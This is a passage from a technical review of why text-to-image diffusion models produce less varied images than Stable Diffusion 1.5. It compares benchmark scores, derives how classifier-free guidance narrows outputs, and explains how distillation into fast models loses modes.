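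Diversity fell in every region as the models advanced. Differences between regions shrank for consistency but grew for realism. West Asia and Africa had the worst Pareto fronts overall. XL narrowed some of the gap by appearing on the fronts for Africa, West Asia and Southeast Asia, and by bringing Africa's consistency and diversity closer to those of Europe and the Americas. XL-Turbo lost most of that gain.

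Astolfi and colleagues also suggest that pushing for realism may strengthen stereotypes. They base this on the lower diversity, the wider spread between regions at the realistic end of the fronts, and their inspection of sample images of objects such as chairs and cars. They did not measure stereotypes directly.

### Scores for models since 2024

Chang, Fang and colleagues (2025) scored a much wider range of models in *OneIG-Bench*. Their benchmark has 1,120 English prompts covering portraits, objects, anime, text in images and questions that need reasoning. The diversity score is one minus the average DreamSim similarity that Astolfi and colleagues used, so a higher score means more variety. An alignment score, again based on questions about the image, measures how well the model followed the prompt.

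Developers now often report results on this benchmark. The scores below for models from Qwen-Image onward come from two developers' reports, *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *Nucleus-Image* (2026). All the models in the table have open weights.

| Model | Year | Alignment | Per-prompt diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 0.565 | 0.429 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 0.688 | 0.296 |
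| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 0.786 | 0.238 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 0.809 | 0.225 |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 0.819 | 0.216 |
| HiDream-I1 | 2025 | 0.829 | 0.186 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 0.882 | 0.197 |
| Z-Image | 2025 | 0.881 | 0.194 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (December update) | 2025 | 0.876 | 0.151 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 2026 | 0.887 | 0.156 |
| GLM-Image | 2026 | 0.805 | 0.213 |
| Nucleus-Image | 2026 | 0.861 | 0.193 |
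| ERNIE-Image | 2026 | 0.891 | 0.169 |

Most of the decline in diversity came early, with a 31% drop from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to XL and a 45% drop from 1.5 to FLUX.1-dev. Since then the decline has been slower and uneven. GLM-Image, from 2026, scores about the same as Lumina 2 from early 2025, while Qwen-Image lost almost a quarter of its diversity in a single update. FLUX.2-klein-9B scores well below FLUX.1-dev, but it is a smaller model built for speed, so it is not a direct equivalent. Fast "Turbo" versions score even lower, at 0.139 for Z-Image-Turbo and 0.123 for ERNIE-Image-Turbo.

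The developers of Nucleus-Image themselves describe its diversity as a known limitation relative to models like Stable Diffusion 1.5.

These scores are less controlled than the earlier comparison because each model has only one score, which reflects its guidance setting as well as the model itself. The only evidence that the gap persists when guidance changes is therefore for the Stable Diffusion versions that Astolfi and colleagues tested. For older models, the figures in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* match those of Chang and colleagues to three decimals, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them and ran only the newer models. The scores also measure only per-prompt diversity. The main evidence on overall diversity in newer models is the density and coverage results of Adamkiewicz and colleagues.

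In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) generated four images per prompt with SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, both distilled models. Diversity per prompt was low for both, with an average Vendi score of 2.0, which means the four images had about as much variety as two unrelated ones. FLUX.1 schnell, the newer model, was slightly more varied by DreamSim distance (0.307 against 0.262).

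Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, found that FLUX.1-dev produced nearly redundant images for "a portrait photo of a woman". When they added random noise to the network's internal activations, the images became more varied and mostly kept their structure. Adding noise to the latent corrupted the images. The researchers conclude that the images look alike because the activations have become too similar across seeds. Their experiment shows that spreading the activations apart can restore some variety, but it doesn't explain why they became similar. Neither study included Stable Diffusion 1.5, so both show a lack of variety in newer models rather than a decline from older ones.

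### Variety that comes from ignoring the prompt

In the table, the models that follow prompts best tend to vary least. Chang and colleagues argue that Stable Diffusion 1.5's high diversity is weak evidence of its quality, because much of that diversity comes from failing to follow the prompt. For example, if a model makes a different mistake each time a user asks for a red car beside a blue house, its images will vary a great deal.

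A comparison between languages supports this. Chang and colleagues translated their prompts into Chinese and added 200 more. All ten models scored in both languages followed the Chinese prompts less well, and seven of them produced more varied images. HiDream-I1 changed the most, with its alignment falling from 0.829 to 0.620 and its diversity rising from 0.186 to 0.300. The model was the same in both cases, so the extra variety probably came from weaker understanding of the Chinese prompts, although the added prompts may have contributed.

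FLUX.1-dev's alignment is 0.22 higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5's, and its diversity is 0.19 lower. If diversity changed with alignment at HiDream-I1's rate, the difference in alignment would account for roughly 0.12 of the diversity gap. At the rate for Lumina 2, whose diversity rose only from 0.216 to 0.240 with Chinese prompts, it would account for roughly 0.06. The relationship was reversed for three of the ten models. Ignoring the prompt therefore probably explains part of Stable Diffusion 1.5's lead in diversity, but how much is very uncertain.

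Prompt length could also have exaggerated the gap. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a 77-token limit, so its images can vary in details that a long prompt gives after that point. However, the gap was also large for prompts of fewer than 30 words, where version 1.5 scored 0.481, XL 0.337, FLUX.1-dev 0.302 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 0.267.

A model can also follow prompts well without having low diversity. Kolors 2.0, a closed model, has almost the same alignment as HiDream-I1 (0.820 against 0.829) but a diversity of 0.300 against 0.186. It matches Stable Diffusion XL's diversity and follows prompts much better. Among models that follow prompts well, it comes closest to reversing the decline in diversity, though it is still far less diverse than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

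### Closed models

Closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, mostly score in the same range as the newer open models. On OneIG-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator scored 0.151 for diversity, Google's Imagen 3 scored 0.188, and Recraft V3 scored 0.205. No comparable score exists for a closed model from 2022, so these scores don't show how much the diversity of closed models has declined since then.

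A developer's newer models do not always produce less varied images. Google's diversity scores rose from 0.188 for Imagen 3 to 0.199 for Imagen 4 and 0.245 for Nano Banana 2.0. The score for ByteDance's Seedream fell from 0.277 in version 3.0 to 0.191 in version 4.0, then rose slightly to 0.207 in version 4.5. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* shows a similar pattern for Seedream on the Chinese prompts, with scores of 0.243, 0.200 and 0.213.

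A closed model's score may also depend on components other than the image generator. The open model ERNIE-Image comes with a prompt enhancer, a small language model that expands a short request into a detailed description. With the enhancer on, ERNIE-Image's diversity rose from 0.169 to 0.241 and the Turbo version's from 0.123 to 0.221, while alignment fell slightly.

Longer prompts normally reduce variety, so the enhancer probably increases it by writing a different description for each image. If so, the added variety comes from the different prompts, and changing the seed alone varies the images no more than before. A closed service could rewrite prompts in the same way without the user seeing it, and the benchmark would measure the added variety as if it came from the image model.

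### Human judgements of specific attributes

The clearest evidence against the trend comes from a human evaluation by Albuquerque and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Annotators compared the variety of images from Imagen 2.5, Imagen 3, DALL·E 3, Flux 1.1 and Muse 2.2 on 86 combinations of a common thing and one attribute, such as an apple and its colour. For each pair of models, they compared ten sets of eight images per prompt, with five annotators on each comparison. The researchers then tested whether one model won on significantly more prompts than the other.

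In human judgements of diversity, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 were never significantly worse than another model, and Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were never significantly better than any. Albuquerque and colleagues read this as an improvement in diversity from older to newer models. Vendi scores for the same images also put Imagen 3, Flux 1.1 and DALL·E 3 above Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, so the result does not depend on human judgement alone.

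This does not contradict the fall in variety since Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the comparison included no version of Stable Diffusion. Newer models could vary more than Imagen 2.5 and still vary less than version 1.5. The two approaches also differ in what they measure, since DreamSim responds to any visible difference between two images, including layout and background, whereas the annotators looked at one attribute. A model that changes the apple's colour but always centres it on the same table would do well with the annotators and worse on DreamSim. That may be why Imagen 3 was among the best models in the human evaluation but among the lowest on OneIG-Bench.

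Attribute tests also find low variety in older models. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models prompts that left an attribute open, such as the shape of a cookie, and then asked about that attribute in each image. Even the most diverse models scored low and often produced images with the same default attribute. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example that text-to-image models mostly generate women for "a teacher".

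A model may be able to draw a wider range of images than it does by default. *DIMCIM* (2025) tests whether a model varies an attribute when the prompt leaves it open, and whether it can produce a specific value when the prompt asks for it. The paper reports a trade-off between these abilities. So a newer model may draw nearly every dog golden when the prompt says only "a dog", yet draw a black dog more reliably than an older model when the prompt asks for one.

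## How guidance trades variety for agreement with the prompt

A model's default images may be less varied than the images it can produce, and guidance is one reason. Almost all text-to-image models rely on guidance because their images are poor without it. *Saddle-Free Guidance* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) compares images generated with and without guidance by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. The images were fuzzy or vague without guidance, and sharp but alike with strong guidance. For a prompt about a squirrel in a tuxedo holding a sign, strong guidance gave every squirrel a similar pose and the same airbrushed look. The comparison used only a few prompts, and the researchers judged the images by eye.

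### The formula

At each step the network guesses the noise in the latent twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Guidance combines the two guesses:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

- z_t is the latent at step t.
- c is the encoded prompt.
- ∅ is an empty prompt, which the network learned to handle in training.
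- The difference in square brackets is the change that the prompt makes to the guess.
- w is the guidance scale, which multiplies that change.

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula returns the guess with the prompt. Above 1, the result moves past that guess. For example, if the guess for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Some papers write the scale as 1 + s, so their s = 0 means w = 1.

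An earlier method steered the sampler with a separate image classifier. In 2022, Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans replaced the classifier with a second prediction from the same network, which is why the technique's full name is classifier-free guidance. Each sampling step runs the network twice instead of once.

### The textbook picture

The best guess of the noise is proportional to the slope of the log-density of noisy images, with the sign reversed. Let p(x|c) be the density of images x that fit the prompt and p(x) the density of all images. Putting the slopes into the formula gives

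$$\nabla \log p(x) + w\,\big[\nabla \log p(x|c) - \nabla \log p(x)\big] = \nabla \log\big[\,p(x|c)^{w}\, p(x)^{1-w}\big]$$

In the textbook account, guided sampling therefore draws images from a density proportional to p(x|c)^w p(x)^(1−w). By Bayes' rule, this is also proportional to p(x|c) · p(c|x)^(w−1), where p(c|x) is the probability of the prompt given the image. The second factor favours images that make the prompt obvious over unusual images that still fit it. For the prompt "a goldfish", a large orange fish in the centre of the picture becomes more likely, and a small one in a murky pond becomes less likely.

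An example with one number per image shows how much variety this removes. Suppose all images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the images that fit the prompt follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Raising a bell curve to a power multiplies the inverse of its variance by that power, so the guided variance v satisfies

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{w}{0.5} + \frac{1-w}{1} = w + 1$$

The variance is 0.5 at w = 1, 0.33 at w = 2, 0.2 at w = 4 and 0.12 at w = 7.5.

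Real guided sampling only approximates this density. At each noise level, the formula multiplies two densities that noise has already blurred, but a correct sampler would need the blurred version of their product, which is different. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved an example of this kind exactly, with variances of 2 and 1. Halving their results gives the variances for the example here:

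| Guidance scale w | Textbook density | Sampler that adds fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 7.5 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.006 |

In this example, both samplers lose more variety than the textbook picture predicts, and the deterministic one loses far more. The two samplers produce the same variance at w = 1 but very different variances at high guidance scales. Errors can also appear in the centre of the output. In a second example, the images for two prompts formed separate clusters, so the textbook density hardly changed with guidance, but both samplers still moved the centre.

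### Why each further gain costs more

In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) calculated how far guided images depart from those at w = 1 as they agree more closely with the prompt. They measure agreement by the average of log(p(x|c)/p(x)) over the generated images. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the guided images and the images at w = 1. For the textbook density, a small further increase in agreement raises the divergence by w − 1 times that increase.

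In the example with variances 1 and 0.5, raising the scale from 1 to 2 increases agreement with the prompt by 0.083 and the KL divergence from the distribution at scale 1 by 0.036. Going from 4 to 7.5 increases agreement by only 0.041 and the divergence by 0.183. The total increase in agreement can never exceed 0.25, but the divergence grows without limit.

Metzer and colleagues also measure how much of the model's full range of images, across all prompts, the guided images still cover. The loss in coverage equals the gain plus the cost, so any gain in agreement reduces coverage. They prove that no sampler can get more agreement than the textbook density at the same cost. When generating zebras with DiT-XL/2, a model that generates images by ImageNet category, real guided sampling fell short of this limit at every guidance scale they tried. The proofs assume perfect noise predictions, which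 trained networks only approximate.

Raising the guidance scale w reduced variety in FLUX.2 Klein-base 4B, a small open model. At w = 1, images from the same prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. At w = 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, images of a corgi riding a bicycle in space all had the same pose and a galaxy backdrop, and differed only in the lighting and the bicycle. Images of houses still varied in building and framing up to w = 13. How much variety a given scale removes therefore depends strongly on the prompt.

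Older models lose variety in the same way. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) found in *Initialization is Half the Battle* that raising the guidance scale from 3.5 to 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered both recall and the Vendi score.

### Concentration around the zero-noise image

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the images for a prompt as a mixture of clusters, for example foxes facing left and foxes facing right, because a single bell curve cannot show what guidance does when several different kinds of image fit the same prompt. They describe the images made without a prompt as a single bell curve, because networks generate much worse images when they have no prompt. These assumptions let them solve for the guided distribution exactly, and they found two effects.

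The first effect magnifies each cluster's features. At w = 3, the centre of each cluster moves to three times its original distance from the overall average, and the variance within the cluster triples. This would explain why strongly guided images exaggerate the typical features of their subject.

The second effect pulls the images together. The magnified clusters would be the whole answer if the starting noise had w times its usual variance. The sampler starts from ordinary noise, which lies closer to zero. As a result, the output concentrates around the image that the sampler would reach if the starting latent contained only zeros. If u is the starting noise that leads to an image x, the magnified distribution gives x a relative weight of

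$$\exp\Big(-\frac{w-1}{2w}\,\lVert u\rVert^2\Big)$$

where the length of u is measured relative to the spread of the clusters. The weight is largest for u = 0 and falls as u moves away from zero.

This concentration has a limit. The factor (w − 1)/(2w) is 0.25 at w = 2 and 0.43 at w = 7.5, and it never reaches 0.5. That alone does not prove the limit, because the noise u that leads to a given image also changes with w. But Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the weighting can never be narrower than a bell curve with the variance of a single cluster, so guidance cannot reduce all the images to one, however high the scale.

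The bound assumes that images made without a prompt spread no more widely than a single cluster, an assumption Pfrommer and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. In the example with variances 1 and 0.5, the two spreads differ, and the variance shrinks towards zero as w grows. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the collapse is bounded in real models.

They tested the predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, using four prompts and eight guidance scales from 0 to 12, with 10,000 images for each combination. They grouped the images made at a scale of 1 into clusters and followed each cluster as the scale rose. In both models, guidance pushed the clusters in the predicted direction but had no net effect in random directions. The distribution within clusters also became lopsided as predicted, with a longer tail towards the centre.

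To test where the images concentrate, they used only the FLUX model and prompts with two common outcomes, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. A latent of zeros gave flat or striped pictures, so they instead removed the low frequencies from ordinary noise, which takes away its coarse layout. They generated 512 images per prompt at each guidance scale, using the same seeds throughout, and labelled the outcomes with a vision-language model.

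As guidance increased, a larger share of images showed the same outcome as the near-zero start, but some still showed the other outcome at a scale of 12. The main results cover the five prompts with the largest increase among those that began nearly evenly split, so they show the effect at its strongest. Because the favoured outcome depends on the prompt and the model rather than the seed, trying more seeds at a high scale will mostly produce that same outcome.

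### The best scale depends on how many images you make

The loss of variety from guidance is easy to miss with only one image per prompt. Wang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at guidance scales of 1, 3.5 and 7 on GenEval2, a benchmark that splits each prompt into separate requirements and scores how well the image meets them. They generated 256 images per prompt and calculated the expected best score among k of them, a version of pass@k for scores that aren't simply pass or fail.

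Guidance scale 7 scored best for a single image. Scale 3.5 overtook it after a few images and stayed ahead, and scale 1 eventually overtook scale 7 as well. Higher guidance made the model succeed more reliably on some prompts, but it also increased the number of prompts for which all 256 images failed. That left fewer prompts that succeeded occasionally, which are the ones where extra attempts help most.

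The reversal was clearest on another benchmark, GenAI-Bench. Guidance scale 1 overtook scale 7 at 16 images, and at 256 images it solved 4.2 percentage points more of the prompts. When a prompt needed two successes to count as solved, scale 1 overtook scale 7 at 32 images.

Moderate guidance sometimes kept its lead. For FLUX.1-dev on GenEval2, a scale of 3.5 beat both 1 and 7 at every number of images tested. Wang and colleagues suggest that well-chosen guidance can improve the first image without the loss that strong guidance causes later. Images made without guidance can also be too poor for extra variety to help them pass.

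These results measure variety only indirectly. Strong guidance also causes visual defects that a checking program may reject, so lower image quality may explain part of scale 7's weakness at large k. The growing number of prompts that never succeed is consistent with a loss of variety, but oversaturated images could produce a similar pattern.

### Guidance built into the weights

Some models no longer calculate the two guesses separately. Black Forest Labs describes FLUX.1-dev as a "guidance-distilled variant" of its base model, FLUX.1 pro, which it offers only through an online service. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* says that the newer model was also trained using guidance distillation.

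In guidance distillation, a teacher model computes the guided guess with the formula above at some scale w. The student sees the latent, the prompt and the number w, and learns to produce the same guess in a single run:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{student}}(z_t, t, c, w) \approx \hat{\varepsilon}_{w}(z_t, t, c)$$

Distilling a guided teacher model into a student halves the number of network runs per step. As Pfrommer and colleagues point out, the student learns the teacher's reduced variety along with its sharper images.

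The guidance setting works differently in FLUX.1-dev than in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it is a multiplier, and setting it to 1 gives exactly the unguided prediction. In FLUX.1-dev it is an input to the network, like the prompt. Setting it to 1 makes the network imitate a weakly guided teacher. The accuracy of the imitation depends on how well the network learned that value, so the result may not match the unguided base model. Training does not determine how the network behaves at values outside the range it covered.

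The setting still changes the images. Yeats and colleagues got very similar scenes from FLUX.1-dev at high values and fuzzy images with guidance turned off. However, the same number need not mean the same amount of guidance in different models. The example code in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 dev* uses 3.5. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) also uses 3.5 for FLUX.1-dev, but specifies that for Stable Diffusion XL its guidance scale refers to classifier-free guidance. The same complication probably affects Wang and colleagues' FLUX.1-dev result. They label the setting as ordinary guidance, but they ran models through a standard software library that normally passes the number to the network as an input. Their finding that 3.5 beat 1 and 7 therefore applies to FLUX.1-dev's own setting and does not show that w = 3.5 in the formula is safe for other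 models.

### How much of the decline guidance explains

Guidance reduces variety within a single model, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses it too. Guidance can explain why newer models produce less varied images only if people run them with more guidance, or if the same amount reduces variety more in newer models.

The comparisons between models do not support the first explanation on its own. In Astolfi and colleagues' tests, no guidance setting let XL match the older versions' variety at moderate levels of agreement with the prompt. Adamkiewicz and colleagues fixed the guidance scale at 2.0 for their generators, a low value meant to preserve variety in training images. Classifiers trained on images made from class names still did worse on real photographs when the images came from newer models. Lowering the guidance scale on a newer model would therefore probably not restore the variety of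 Stable Diffusion 1.5.

However, fixing the scale at 2.0 does not give every model the same amount of guidance. The paper describes no separate setting for FLUX.1-dev, which has guidance built into the network and takes the 2.0 as an input. The fast models in the comparison are also distilled, and distillation may have narrowed their output regardless of the setting.

Even among models that use the ordinary formula, the same scale can have different effects, because w multiplies the gap between the model's guesses with and without the prompt. Li and colleagues measured this gap at the first step for 1,000 prompts, with ten seeds each, and found that prompts with a larger gap gave less varied images, with a correlation of −0.4. Metzer and colleagues found that, at the same scale, the 4B version of FLUX.2 Klein drew zebras in natural surroundings, while the 9B version placed them on a plain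 white background.

Guidance can also widen an existing difference. Take the example with variances 1 and 0.5 and add a newer model that follows the prompt more tightly, with a variance of 0.25 for the images that fit it. In the textbook picture, the guided variances of the two models are:

| Guidance scale w | Older model | Newer model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
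| 7.5 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 2.8 |

The newer model's distribution is narrower even without guidance, and the ratio between the two models' widths grows with the guidance scale. Newer models follow prompts more closely, so guidance may well make them lose more variety at the same scale. This is an inference from a simple example, and none of these studies measured the effect across model generations.

The cleanest test would compare old and new base models at w = 1, where guidance has no effect, so any remaining difference would have to come from training. Metzer and colleagues show that one 2026 model's images vary widely at this setting, which suggests that guidance causes much of the sameness its users see. They did not run Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same prompts, so their images cannot show whether the newer model is still less varied than the older one without guidance.

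## How distillation into fast models narrows the output

The guidance distillation used to make FLUX.1-dev halves the number of network runs per step. Step distillation cuts the number of steps. A developer trains a second network (the student), usually a copy of the finished, slow model (the teacher), to make similar images in one to four steps. Stable Diffusion XL normally needs about 100 network runs per image, two in each of 50 steps, while a four-step student needs four.

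Fast versions usually produce less varied images for a given prompt than the models they are distilled from, as the OneIG-Bench scores of the Turbo models suggest. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that FLUX.2 klein 4B, a fast model, generates nearly the same picture for every seed when given the prompt "cat with sunglasses".

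Distillation adds to the loss of diversity, by an amount that seems to depend on what the developer trains the student model to match. It can't explain the whole decline since Stable Diffusion 1.5, because slow models such as Stable Diffusion XL also produce less varied images.

### Why the teacher cannot simply take fewer steps

The path from noise to image is curved, so a sampler that takes a few large steps leaves it. Suppose one number in the latent should go from 1.0 to 0.2, but the teacher first predicts that it falls by 1.5 per unit of time. One step over the whole unit gives −0.5 instead of 0.2. With 50 small steps, the teacher can correct its direction along the way. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* that the path would curve even if the network's predictions were perfect, so a better teacher would not remove the problem.

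The student therefore has to learn the result of many small steps at once. Consistency and trajectory objectives compare the student with the teacher separately for each starting point. Distribution-matching and adversarial objectives measure only how closely the student's images as a group resemble the target images. This lets the student produce a different image from a given seed than the teacher would, which also makes it easier for many seeds to produce the same image.

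### Distribution matching

In distribution matching distillation (DMD), each training update works as follows:

1. The student turns random noise into an image.
2. The training program adds fresh noise to that image.
3. The frozen teacher estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more typical of the teacher's output. A second diffusion model, which the program keeps retraining on the student's images, estimates the same thing for the student's output.
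4. The program changes the student so that its image moves in the teacher's direction minus the student's.

The subtraction in the last step keeps the student from producing only the teacher's most likely image, because it pushes images away from regions of image space where the student already produces many.

The first version of DMD also had a regression loss. The developers stored the teacher's pictures for many seeds and penalised the student when the same seed gave a different picture. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, removed this loss to create DMD2, although they credit it with ensuring "mode coverage" (a mode is one cluster of similar outputs, such as goldfish in bowls). They removed it because preparing the stored images for Stable Diffusion XL would have taken about 700 GPU-days, and because copying the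 teacher's images limited the student to the teacher's quality.

DMD2 instead updates the second diffusion model five times for every student update and adds an adversarial loss, which compares the student's images with real photographs. On small ImageNet images, FID improved from 2.62 to 1.51. But the training no longer assigns each seed its own image.

Yin and colleagues ran the teacher at a guidance scale of 8 when they distilled Stable Diffusion XL, so the student was also trained to match a narrower range of images than the teacher can produce.

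### Why reverse KL tolerates missing images

DMD approximately minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the student's distribution of images for a prompt and p is the teacher's, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over the student's images, of the log-ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. Suppose 90% of the teacher's goldfish are in bowls and 10% are in ponds, and the student draws only bowls but otherwise matches the teacher. Each bowl image is then 1/0.9 times as likely from the student as from the teacher, so the divergence is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A student that leaves out half of the teacher's output but otherwise matches it has a divergence of only ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

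The forward divergence averages over the teacher's images instead. It would be infinite in both cases, because the teacher produces pond images and the student never does.

*CoDMD* (2026) gives the general result that if the teacher's output consists of separate groups and the student reproduces only one, the reverse divergence is −log π, where π is that group's share. A student that can reproduce only one group therefore minimizes the divergence by reproducing the most common one.

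Training also does little to change the bowl-only student. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) explains that the student makes no pond images, so no update comes from that region. In the bowl region, the student's density is the teacher's multiplied by a constant. Taking the slope of the logarithm removes the constant, so the two directions in step 4 are equal and cancel.

The noise that DMD adds before comparing images weakens this argument. Enough noise makes the bowl and pond images overlap, so the student's images can carry some information about the missing ponds. However, adding the same noise to both distributions cannot increase the KL divergence, so it is at most 0.105 at any noise level.

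The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so a perfect student would keep the ponds. A real student has limited capacity, and if it covers both kinds of goldfish image, it may also produce some that fall in between, such as a bowl dissolving into a pond. Suppose these make up 2% of its images and are e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely from the student as from the teacher, while the other 98% match the teacher's proportions. The divergence is then 0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.18. Leaving out the ponds gives a lower divergence, 0.105.

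This makes losing modes likely but not inevitable. *DistillAlign* (2026), a paper on video models, describes lost coverage as an inherent tendency of the objective. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its distribution-matching students kept the teacher's diversity, but those students generated text, so the result may not apply to images.

### Adversarial distillation

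Adversarial distillation trains the student to fool a second network, the discriminator, as in a GAN. Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) used this method to make SDXL-Turbo in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (ADD). They added a second loss to keep the student close to the teacher. To compute it, they added noise to the student's image, had the frozen teacher remove the noise, and penalised the squared difference between the result and the student's image.

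In tests on a smaller model, the adversarial loss alone gave an FID of 20.8, and adding the second loss improved it only to 20.6. The second loss alone failed, with an FID of 315.6. Sauer and colleagues report that the finished model had more realistic textures than its teacher but slightly less diversity.

An adversarial loss also responds weakly to missing images. In the goldfish example, an ideal discriminator would learn that every pond image is real. It would give each of the student's bowl images a 47% chance of being real (0.9/1.9), compared with 50% if nothing were missing. That small penalty is the same for every bowl image, so it does not push the student toward ponds. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) argues that an adversarial loss alone does not make the student follow the teacher's paths, so nothing enforces coverage.

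Adversarial training can still increase diversity when the fast model would otherwise learn only from a strongly guided teacher. Yin and colleagues note that giving DMD2's adversarial loss more weight would make its images more diverse, because the real photographs used in that loss vary more than the guided teacher's images.

### Consistency and trajectory matching

Latent consistency models (LCMs) learn to predict the image at the end of the teacher's denoising path. In *Latent Consistency Models*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023) add noise to a training image's latent and use the guided teacher to move it a short way along that path. The student predicts the final image from both points, and the loss penalises any difference between the two predictions, since points on the same path should lead to the same image. The student also takes the guidance scale as an input, so it learns the endpoints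 of guided paths.

MeanFlow learns the average velocity over a stretch of the path. If v is the velocity at one moment, the average between times r and t is

$$u(z_t, r, t) = \frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(z_\tau, \tau)\,d\tau$$

In the earlier example, the average velocity is 0.8, and one step with it goes from 1.0 to exactly 0.2. Computing the integral during training would be too slow. Geng and colleagues avoid this by multiplying both sides by t − r and differentiating with respect to t, which gives

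$$u = v - (t-r)\frac{du}{dt}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the velocity at one moment and the rate at which the network's output changes, and the program can compute both. Geng and colleagues trained their models from scratch, without a teacher, but the same equation can also be used to train a student on a teacher's velocities.

With either method, if 10% of the teacher's seeds lead to ponds, a student that draws bowls for those seeds gets the endpoint wrong in 10% of its training cases, which directly raises its training loss. A student trained this way that can't learn the endpoints accurately is likely to produce a blurry compromise between several images. Sauer and colleagues criticise earlier fast models for often producing blurry images in four steps.

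Many fast models combine training objectives. *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026), a survey, describes Sana-Sprint, which adds an adversarial loss to consistency training and makes a 1024 × 1024 image in about 0.1 seconds. Results for such a model can't show which objective narrowed its output.

### Students compared with their teachers

Yin and colleagues compared four models distilled from Stable Diffusion XL, each generating images in four steps. They made four images per prompt and measured the average distance between them with LPIPS, which compares the features of two images position by position. They used CLIP to measure how well the images matched the prompt.

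| Model | Objective | Diversity (LPIPS) | Agreement (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, guidance 8 | Teacher | 0.64 | 0.335 |
| SDXL-Lightning | Trajectory and adversarial | 0.63 | 0.323 |
| LCM-SDXL | Consistency | 0.61 | 0.317 |
| DMD2 | Distribution matching and adversarial | 0.61 | 0.332 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Adversarial and score distillation | 0.58 | 0.334 |

All four students were less diverse than the teacher, and SDXL-Turbo was the least diverse, which agrees with Astolfi and colleagues' results for the same model. The differences are small, though, and the consistency model was no more diverse than DMD2. LPIPS may understate the loss, because two nearly identical dogs in slightly different positions count as quite different. Yin and colleagues also suspect that some of SDXL-Lightning's variety comes from images that don't follow the prompt.

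Wang and colleagues found a clearer loss by generating 256 images per prompt for five pairs of teachers and students. They scored the images on four benchmarks that measure how well images follow prompts, which gave 20 comparisons. Every student beat its teacher when each model made one image per prompt. As the number of images grew, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved LCM-SDXL, a student trained with a consistency objective.

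On GenAI-Bench, one of the four benchmarks, they also calculated pass@k, where an image passed if it reached a fixed score:

| Teacher and student | Images per prompt when the teacher overtakes | Teacher's lead at 256 images (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Turbo | 8 | 6.3 |
| Sana and Sana-Sprint | 8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-Image and Lightning | 4 | 8.3 |
| Z-Image and Z-Image-Turbo | 8 | 10.8 |
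| Stable Diffusion XL and LCM-SDXL | 256 | 0.4 |

By this count, even LCM-SDXL eventually fell slightly behind its teacher, though it stayed 0.9 points ahead when a prompt needed two successful images. The exact number of images at which a model falls behind its teacher depends on the passing score, and in some cases it moved close to 256 under the strictest score.

These comparisons are per image, not per unit of computing time. With 4 network runs per image instead of 100, a user could make 25 student images with the computation needed for one teacher image, but that helps only if the extra images differ. On GenEval2, Z-Image-Turbo still had no successful image for 16.8% of the prompts after 256 attempts, compared with 1.1% for Z-Image.

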